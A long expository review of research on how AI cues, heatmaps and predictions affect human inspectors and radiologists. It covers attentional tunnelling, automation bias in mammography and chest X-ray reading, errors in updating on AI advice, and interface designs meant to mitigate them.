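Researchers have studied marks like these, as visual cueing, for at least three decades. They distinguish an indirect cue, which signals that a target is present, from a direct cue, which shows where it is. People given a direct cue find the marked target more often but find unmarked targets less often. Researchers have found this second effect, called attentional tunnelling, in X-ray reading, luggage screening, endoscopic surgery and the monitoring of military terrain.

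An inspector can examine only one small area closely at a time, so searching an image means choosing where to look next and when to stop. A mark affects both choices. It leads the inspector to examine one area first, and whatever they find there can seem to settle the question, so they stop before checking the other areas.

The marks that help most also tend to narrow the search most. In 1993, Krupinski and colleagues compared ways of marking tumours on medical images. A complete circle made readers better at finding tumours inside it than a dashed circle or a pair of bars did, but worse at finding tumours elsewhere. Reliable cues and difficult tasks also increase both the benefit of correct cues and the harm from misplaced ones. Consistent with this, the harder of the chocolate experiments produced a larger gain from correct boxes and a larger loss from misplaced ones. The effect of cues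 also depends on the reader's skill. In one mammography study, cues helped weaker readers but made the best readers perform worse.

False alarms did no harm in the chocolate experiments, although they often do in other research. Müller and colleagues attribute this to their material. A chocolate bar is either intact or damaged, so a glance into the box shows whether an alarm is false. A faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to dismiss, and a mark around it may make it look more suspicious than it is.

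Some features of the experiments make it hard to predict how large these effects would be in a factory. Two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, which gave participants a reason to keep searching that an inspector of mostly sound products wouldn't have. The participants weren't professional inspectors, and the hand-placed boxes were neater than most heatmaps.

### What 68 studies of saliency maps found

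Müller also wrote the review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, based on a literature search in February 2024. It excludes studies with simulated AI, so it doesn't cover the chocolate experiments. In 47 of the studies, researchers compared people who saw saliency maps (heatmaps and similar highlights) with people who didn't. The maps helped in 55% of these studies, had no effect in 70% and hindered people in 30%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find a benefit for some images or people and none for others.

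Müller sorts the studies by what people had to judge. In AI-focused tasks, they judged the AI, for example by predicting its answer, guessing whether it was right, or noticing that it relied on an irrelevant feature of the images. In image-focused tasks, such as naming a bird or deciding whether a scan showed a tumour, they judged the image itself. Benefits were less common in image-focused tasks, which include inspection.

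The maps usually helped people in AI-focused tasks only when the AI was wrong, and in image-focused tasks only when it was right. The chocolate results follow the same pattern as the image-focused studies.

A plausible reason is that a saliency map is direct evidence about the AI but only indirect evidence about the object. If the map for "dog" highlights the grass, it helps a person predict whether the AI will make mistakes but does very little to help them identify what is in the photograph.

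About 69% of the reviewed studies used general image collections, mostly of things that lay people recognise easily, so participants seldom needed help finding the object. An inspector looking for a hairline crack does need that help, so a correct highlight may improve inspection more than it improves the average image-focused task, as it did in the Siemens factory. The review supports this to some extent, since the effects depended on the mental work a task required. The method used to draw the map had surprisingly little influence.

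The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of studies. Only about half of them reported statistical tests of human performance, and only six used experts in the relevant field. The percentages are also based on counts of results and don't account for their size.

### A small average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. The studies covered many kinds of classification tasks, not just images. People who received an AI prediction with an explanation outperformed people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). This comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

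The more useful comparison is with people who received an AI prediction without an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, explanations raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with an explanation would outscore one without about 52 or 53 times in 100. By a rough calculation, the heatmap in the Siemens factory raised scores by about one standard deviation, which is an unusually good result.

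Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how it assigned people to groups and how many it later excluded. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

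The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, which include heatmaps, 0.07 for explanations by similar examples, and -0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give another answer. Haag thinks an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. That would explain why showing people where to look helps them search a crowded circuit board but not name a bird.

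Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy or the validity of its explanations mattered, because too few studies reported the necessary information. Both mattered a great deal in the chocolate experiments. A small average effect can hide large gains and losses. In the second chocolate experiment, for example, participants made errors about 23% of the time both with and without boxes, if each of the five situations counts equally.

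### Chest X-rays with wrong advice

A highlight can also support a wrong verdict. *Radiology*, the journal of the Radiological Society of North America, published an experiment on this in November 2024. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States (132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians) each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. They first examined each X-ray without assistance, then received advice from a simulated AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

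The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two types of explanation. A local explanation put a box around the region the AI's advice was based on. A global explanation showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
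| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, the boxes led to more correct diagnoses. Radiologists benefited only when the AI displayed low confidence, and the other physicians only when it displayed high confidence. Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a box.

When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. The small difference between the two isn't statistically significant, but each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It's also impossible to tell how much of the failure was due to the AI, because no group worked without advice and a panel of radiologists had chosen the cases partly because they posed known difficulties.

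Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Speed is an imperfect measure of simple trust, since a box can also help physicians verify the advice faster by showing them where to look. Faster agreement with wrong advice is still worrying, and Paul Yi, one of the radiologists who ran the experiment, warned colleagues through RSNA about relying too much on the computer. The physicians' ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they didn't find either type of explanation significantly more useful.

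The physicians and the chocolate inspectors made opposite mistakes. The inspectors could see that the box was empty, so they rejected the correct verdict too. The physicians had to interpret an ambiguous image, and many made the wrong diagnosis that the box supported. Whether a wrong highlight leads to too much or too little trust may depend on how easily the inspector can tell that the box is empty.

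### Marking where the AI is unsure

Another option is to mark the places where the AI is most likely to be wrong. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people who corrected boxes that an AI detector had drawn around objects in street scenes. People do this work to prepare training data for self-driving cars. A detector can label a cyclist with high confidence and still draw the box too wide, so confidence in the label doesn't show whether the edges are right.

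The researchers' detector estimated the uncertainty of each box edge separately. They randomly gave some participants plain boxes and others boxes with borders coloured from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). They then measured the overlap with carefully redrawn boxes, defined as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The detector alone achieved an overlap of 86.9%. Participants with plain boxes raised it to 88.28%, and those with coloured borders raised it to 88.98%. The 0.7-point difference means that the group with coloured borders improved on the detector by about 50% more than the group with plain boxes. They were also 7.2% faster, taking 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7.

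The colours led participants to adjust the uncertain boxes and leave the accurate ones alone, whereas with plain boxes they tended to do the opposite. The colours did not help significantly on easy images but helped more on difficult ones, as one would expect if they worked by guiding attention.

The overall gain is no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, although it remains significant on the medium and difficult images. The evidence for the time saving is weaker, and under a stricter two-sided test the saving is significant only on those images.

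For inspection, the main concern is again that the colours can draw attention away from the detector's errors. Participants were less likely to edit a box that the detector marked as certain, which saves time when the detector is right but makes its errors more likely to go uncorrected. Uncertainty colours could help an inspector judge how far a marked crack extends, but they wouldn't help with a crack that the detector missed, because it would have no box to colour.

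### Explaining the explanation in words

Heatmaps can be hard to interpret, so some researchers have added text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people looked at charts and images from seven decision scenarios, with and without explanations written by a large language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A heatmap was only one of several kinds of display. Participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 higher with the text, on five-point scales. Those with the least experience of explainable AI gained the most.

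The experiment didn't measure whether participants made better decisions. Higher trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable. A fluent paragraph about a misplaced heatmap might make the wrong location more convincing. The article cites earlier research in which wrong explanations of correct advice led people to adopt faulty reasoning and keep it after they stopped working with the AI.

Spitzer and colleagues (2026) measured diagnostic accuracy in an experiment on written explanations for radiology. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news report on their work, physicians performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format that doctors know well. The model was explaining its own advice rather than describing another system's heatmap,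 but the result shows that the form of a text can affect whether doctors catch an error.

### Varying the amount of detail

An inspection screen could also vary how much explanation it shows from case to case. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes a rule with three levels, based on the AI's confidence and how hazardous the product is. Above a confidence of 0.90, the inspector sees only "OK" or "NG" (not good) and a few figures. Between 0.60 and 0.90, the screen adds a faint overlay and lets the inspector open further details. At 0.60 or below, it automatically shows the location, the measurements and notes on the uncertainty. For a hazardous product, this full display appears at 0.90 or below. Factories could adjust these thresholds.

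Aharari also designed the proposal's two screens for different paces of work. One is for trays of frozen seafood, where an operator checks one tray at a time and can pause to look at the evidence. The other is for packaged food on a conveyor belt, where an operator watches a continuous flow and needs to notice the occasional problem without having to sort through constant alerts.

Nobody has tested whether the rule helps. Aharari built prototypes of the two screens and listed what a future evaluation should measure, including response times, missed defects and workload.

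Such a test should include confident errors, because the rule depends entirely on the AI's confidence being low when it makes a mistake. If the AI passes a defective part with a confidence of 0.95, the inspector sees a plain "OK" and no evidence, even if the product is hazardous. Hiding the overlay would prevent a misplaced highlight from distracting the inspector, but the inspector would have no particular reason to search the part.

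## Radiologists who see an AI prediction before deciding

Hospitals that buy AI for reading scans usually leave the final decision to a radiologist, who is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this safeguard by showing radiologists AI predictions that included errors. The radiologists corrected some of the errors and adopted many others. In the largest experiment, seeing the predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

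### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, after seeing suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from 1 (nothing found) to 5 (very probably cancer). The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

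| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right category to only five or six of the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong one. The inexperienced radiologists got two or three right and were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

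The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying the system. At the rates in the table, the very experienced group would have rated about 71% of the 40 mammograms correctly, and the inexperienced group about 62%. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% correctly.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the 12 without one. Those images may have been harder than the rest. A rating that was off by one category also counted as wrong, and many such errors would not mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures don't apply directly to practice. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably soon lose its users' trust.

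A later experiment in Milan used a real AI system and made its errors less obvious. In 2024, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms for *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases, and in about 17% when it came with a heatmap, though the heatmap session always came last.

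Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated harmless scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI marked a false aneurysm on the same scans, the number fell to 7. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings with or without the false marks. Each group had so few readers that one unusually sceptical person could account for much of the difference.

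### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacked. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately chose many mammograms that the AI had got wrong, including 14 of the 40 that showed cancer.

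For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. If an inspector's detection rate fell the same way in the invented factory, the inspector would miss about 4 of the 7 defective parts the AI passed, instead of 2.

Surprisingly, on healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% when working alone to 39% with the AI. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The AI had put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this image when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores seem to have reassured them.

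Both changes mean that the readers recalled fewer women with the AI's help. Because the AI always came in the second round, a general reluctance to recall women in that round could have contributed to both. The eye-tracking data help only modestly in separating this reluctance from the AI's effect. When reading the missed cancers, the readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small change compared with the large fall in detection.

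A narrower search can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Correctly placed boxes had the same effect in the chocolate experiments.

### Chest X-rays with and without AI

The experiments with planted or selected errors show what happens when the AI is wrong, but in ordinary use it is mostly right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured the overall effect of AI predictions on 227 professional radiologists, using unaltered predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical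 history, both or neither.

The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. This information can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia becomes more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer if not.

Most of the radiologists assessed 60 patients, 15 in each experimental condition, in random order. For each patient, they moved a slider to give the probability of each medical condition and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Since no definitive test exists for many chest conditions, the researchers measured accuracy by how closely the answers matched the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

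One measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition is rated more likely to have it than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.0. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided estimate scored 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

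The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. They also took about 4% longer to read each case. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because the predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. They helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and when the radiologist was unsure. They hurt when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who used probabilities correctly would not lose accuracy on average from extra information, because at worst the information would make no difference.

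### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two errors radiologists make when revising their estimates. An invented example with simple numbers illustrates both errors.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4). The AI then flags the image. Across all patients, it flags diseased X-rays four times as often as healthy ones. But its flag is based largely on the same shadow, so among X-rays that look like this one to the radiologist, it flags diseased ones only 1.5 times as often as healthy ones. The flag should therefore raise the odds to 1.5 to 4, a chance of 27%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 50%, an error that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect.

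The other error, automation neglect, is to give the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. In their model,

odds after seeing the AI = (odds before)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

Correct use means that b and d are both 1 and the strength of the evidence accounts for the overlap. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias, as the paper defines it, means that b is larger than d. If d is 1 and b is 0.5, the AI's evidence counts only as its square root.

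| How the radiologist treats the flag | Odds multiplied by | Estimated chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees it | 1 | 20% |
| Uses it correctly | 1.5 | 27% |
| Gives it too little weight | 1.2 | 23% |
| Forgets the overlap | 4 | 50% |
| Makes both errors | 2 | 33% |

If the radiologist orders a follow-up whenever the chance exceeds 30%, the right decision is not to order one. The radiologist would have decided correctly without the AI, but orders the follow-up after making both errors. Giving the AI too little weight is harmless by comparison, because the estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and any resulting change in the decision is an improvement.

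The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both errors. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight.

This finding is compatible with Dratsch's, in which radiologists trusted the AI too much. The radiologist in the last row of the table gives the AI only half the weight that its apparent evidence deserves, yet still makes a wrong decision because of it. How often people adopt wrong advice is a separate measurement from how much weight they give to advice in general. The experiments also differed in what they showed participants. Dratsch's participants saw a single category after ten correct suggestions, while Agarwal's saw probabilities and had some idea of the system's limits.

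Radiologists also disregard good AI advice in practice. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a screening trial of 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed every flagged mammogram before deciding whom to recall. They recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag.

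### Assigning each case to one or the other

If radiologists are bad at combining AI predictions with their own readings, a hospital might do better by not asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's score to calculate whether each case should be decided by the radiologist alone, the radiologist with AI, or the AI alone. For each option, they added the expected cost of wrong decisions to the cost of the radiologist's time, then chose the option with the lowest total. Most cases went to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

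This recommendation compensates for mistakes radiologists make when combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, and better training might reduce those mistakes. For a radiologist who used probabilities correctly, the best plan would be to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show its predictions in all the others. Agarwal and colleagues found that many more patients should have a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the two properly.

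The recommendation also has practical difficulties. The calculation treats each condition on an X-ray separately, but letting the AI decide about one condition saves little time if a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for another. If the AI handles the cases in which its confidence is high, radiologists would also learn that the cases they receive are the doubtful ones, and the experiment did not test the effect of that knowledge. Finally, the AI's confidence has to be a reliable guide to when it is likely to be right, which can stop being true after a change in equipment or patients.

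*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) provides some mathematical support for dividing the cases. In its setup, a human and an AI each give a well-calibrated probability, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule essentially always sides with the same party, it does worse than the less accurate party in some situations. One safe exception is for a party to step in only where the answer is obvious, which requires more than high confidence.

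The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible pattern of errors. A hospital that has measured how its own radiologists and AI err can often do better, as the combined score of 0.88 suggests. But the theorem shows why using both is not a safe default without such measurements.

### Why experience is a poor guide

A hospital could perhaps show AI predictions only to the radiologists who benefit from them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to identify those radiologists. They analysed 140 radiologists from the same project as Agarwal and colleagues, so their study is a closer look at those data, not independent evidence. It covered 15 chest findings instead of two.

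Without AI, the radiologists' average error ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI ranged from a 1.3-point increase in one radiologist's error to a 1.4-point reduction in another's. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the range was much wider, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Yu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. If they had known in advance who would benefit, they could have split the radiologists into one half that gained 0.47 points on average and another that lost 0.36. When they split them using the three characteristics together, the group predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points and the other gained 0.09, which is practically the same.

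Skill without AI did not predict the benefit either, which is surprising because weaker readers have more room to improve. Yu and colleagues show how easily researchers can find such a link by mistake. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a few cases will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. If the same cases are used to measure both skill and improvement, unlucky radiologists look both weak and helped by the AI. Yu and colleagues found a strong link when they deliberately used the same cases for both, but it was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

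They offer no firm explanation for why experience matters so little. One possibility is that experienced readers, who were better at resisting wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment, also gain less from right ones. An average over all cases would mix the two effects. Dratsch measured only how readers performed when given particular suggestions, so the two studies can both be correct.

The AI's own accuracy was a better predictor of whether it helped radiologists. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts', radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 16.8 points. Only 371 readings fell in this second group, compared with 176,130 in the first, so they barely affect the overall average, which could still look reassuring to a hospital.

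The AI's overestimates of disease harmed radiologists' accuracy more than underestimates of the same size. This differs from the British mammography experiment, where readers coped well with false alarms but badly with missed cancers. The difference may come from how accuracy was measured. Most of the 15 findings are absent from most X-rays, so a low AI prediction often pulls a radiologist's overestimate closer to the truth. This lowers the average error, even though low predictions can also lead radiologists to miss disease in patients who have it.

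Yu and colleagues conclude that hospitals should measure how each radiologist responds to the AI on a realistic set of cases before deciding who should use it. Radiologists would have to read many cases for this, especially for rare diseases, and their responses might change over time.

### Overruling the AI less often

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists at one hospital system over more than 100,000 scans, as the hospitals introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

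The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Patient mortality did not change while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. That is encouraging, but deaths are a crude measure of accuracy, because many missed embolisms are not fatal and many patients die of other causes.

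The radiologists also differed greatly in how often they accepted the AI's positive findings. Some rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. A hospital that relies on its radiologists as a safeguard is therefore much better protected on some shifts than on others.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Radiologists are not unusual in failing to get the best out of an AI. In the meta-analysis discussed earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), human-AI combinations beat the better partner on average only where humans outperformed the AI. Most radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did not outperform the AI.

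Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to search the literature, select 420 papers and extract the results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, close to the 0.64 found in 2024. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), compared with 0.23 in 2024. The two analyses share almost no papers, so better technology had not removed this shortfall by the autumn of 2026.

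Human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of the task, which fits Agarwal's argument for dividing the work. But this comparison was exploratory, and experiments with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, and the human checks on the AI agents' work were small. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so its findings apply more to chatbots than to the image classifiers that inspectors typically use.

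### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest remedy is to have radiologists reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's prediction. In the 2026 opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, the breast radiologist who led the Milan experiment, calls this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. A radiologist who has committed to a finding has already searched the whole image, so the AI can't narrow that search.

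Older research on computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's systems, gives some support for judging before seeing the AI's prediction. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes studies in which radiologists who saw the computer's marks from the start read mammograms less accurately when the system was poor. In another study, they read faster than unaided colleagues but missed more. Radiologists who judged first would lose that time saving.

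The newer experiments are less encouraging. In one part of Agarwal's project, 35 radiologists diagnosed 50 patients without AI and then diagnosed the same patients again with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. The 220 American physicians who received simulated advice on chest X-rays had also examined each image before seeing the advice. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of their final diagnoses were wrong too, so forming an opinion first evidently doesn't stop people from abandoning it.

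Neither experiment was designed to compare judging first with seeing the AI prediction immediately, so judging first could still reduce errors. How much time it would add is also uncertain. The 35 radiologists in Agarwal's experiment took an average of 155 seconds per reading, so two complete readings would take over five minutes per patient. Briefly checking the AI's output after a first reading would add much less time, but the experiment did not measure how much.

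A stricter version would hide the AI's answer from the radiologist. The radiologist would enter a probability, and software would combine it with the AI's, as the formula that scored 0.88 did. This would avoid both updating errors. Agarwal and colleagues point out that radiologists might then respond strategically, for example by exaggerating their estimates to get the decision they want, but leave that question to future research.

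### Buttons, warnings and bonuses

Another option is to hide the prediction until the radiologist asks for it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did this with 92 radiologists, who each examined 15 pairs of mammograms and had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. Of the 30 suggestions, one for each breast, 8 were wrong. The radiologists still tended to follow the suggestions, both right and wrong. Because everyone had the button, the experiment can't show whether hiding the suggestion was better than displaying it automatically. A hurried radiologist can also press the button straight away, so it doesn't ensure an independent judgement.

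The same researchers tested warnings by randomly assigning some of the radiologists to watch a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, a video about its strengths, one about both, or no video. The videos had little effect on how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the diagnoses. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, clinicians reading chest X-rays have followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

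Radiologists can't tell from a general warning which predictions to distrust, so more specific information might work better. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that systems show the probability of each output, that hospitals teach users how the system works out its predictions, and that users feel accountable for their decisions. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had already received much of this. They saw probabilities, studied the AI's performance figures, looked at 50 example cases and passed a comprehension test. Some, chosen at random, could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference. The training did not prevent the updating errors, and without an untrained group, the study can't show whether it reduced them.

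This training told participants that the AI used only the X-ray, but it did not otherwise cover the overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's. Practice with immediate feedback on cases where the same shadow had influenced both would address the error more directly. It would take time only during training, rather than on every scan.

### Changing what the AI shows

Designers can also change which predictions appear. Taib and colleagues recommend setting the operating threshold with the human reader in mind. The readers in their study dismissed many false alarms but overlooked cancers that the AI had missed, so a lower threshold might reduce the most serious errors, but the extra marks could slow the work. AuntMinnie reports median reading times of 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although more complicated images may explain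 some of the difference.

Agarwal's results suggest a different change, which is to hide uncertain predictions, because those did the most harm. However, the AI in the mammography experiment displayed no mark for areas that scored below 10, and the empty screen may have led readers to search less carefully. If a system hides uncertain predictions, the screen has to show whether the AI found nothing or its prediction was hidden. Otherwise, the radiologist may mistake a hidden prediction for a negative result.

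## Tools that let inspectors adjust and correct the system

The radiologists in these experiments could follow or ignore the AI's prediction but could not change how the system worked. Other tools give users more control. There are at least four kinds, which differ in how far the effect of a single action spreads.

| Kind of control | Example | What one action affects |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling a result | Approving a part that the AI rejected | That part |
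| Changing the operating threshold | Flagging parts that score above 60 instead of 70 | Every later part |
| Refining what the system looks for | Searching for past cases that resemble one corner of an image | The current search |
| Correcting the model | Telling the AI that a texture it flagged is normal | Later parts that look similar |

A mistaken override lets one bad part through. A mistaken correction to the model can let through every later part with the same fault.

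### Refining a search for similar tissue

Pathologists, who diagnose cancer from tissue samples, often look up similar images when they are unsure. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) describe SMILY, a search tool they built at Google for this purpose. It shows similar images from past patients with their diagnoses, so that the pathologist can compare them with the new case, but it doesn't suggest a diagnosis itself.

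A neural network turns each image into 128 numbers, which work like coordinates, and SMILY shows the 15 or so images that lie closest to the new one. The difficulty is that similarity depends on the question. A pathologist interested in one gland may get images that share an irrelevant patch of inflammation. SMILY therefore offers three ways to refine a search:

- Cropping the image makes the tool search for the selected region only.
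- Picking good examples from the results makes it average their coordinates and search around that point.
- Moving a slider asks for more or less of a medical feature, such as fused glands, which help to separate two grades of prostate cancer.

To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained each feature. For each feature, a simple classifier then found the direction in the coordinates that separated images with the feature from images without it. The feature's slider moves the search point along this direction. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction. None of the three controls alters the neural network.

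In a first test, pathologists rated how strongly the desired feature appeared in the results, without knowing which results came from a refined search. On a seven-point scale, cropping raised the rating from 2.8 to 5.3, examples from 2.8 to 4.6 and sliders from 2.6 to 5.4.

Twelve other pathologists then diagnosed six prostate images that colleagues had disagreed about, three with SMILY and three with a plain list of similar images. They rated SMILY's results more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and its capability higher (6.0 against 4.7), and all 12 preferred it. Their diagnoses were not significantly more or less accurate with SMILY than with the plain list, but with 36 diagnoses per tool, the study could have detected only a very large difference. It therefore shows that control increased trust, but not that the extra trust was deserved.

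The pathologists also used the controls to investigate the algorithm. When a search returned an unexpected diagnosis, some cropped out the feature they suspected of causing it and searched again, to find out whether they or the software had made the mistake. Users can't run this kind of test with a heatmap. But they can also adjust a search until it agrees with their first idea. Cai and colleagues suggest warning users when a refinement has produced more evidence for a diagnosis they aren't considering.

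### Why a little control increases acceptance

Control also affects whether people will use an AI. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points.

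A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model. People were more likely to choose the model if they had some control over it, but the amount of control made little difference. It was chosen by 47% of those who could not adjust it, 71% of those who could adjust it by 10 points, 71% at 5 points and 68% at 2 points.

Limits on adjustment also improved accuracy. In the second round of a third experiment, participants who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. Participants picked their own method, which could distort the comparison, but groups offered the limited adjustment also did better than groups offered the free one.

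Inspectors will probably accept an AI more readily if they can adjust it slightly. Their acceptance is therefore poor evidence that the control is useful, because they might be just as content with a setting that is too weak to correct a serious error.

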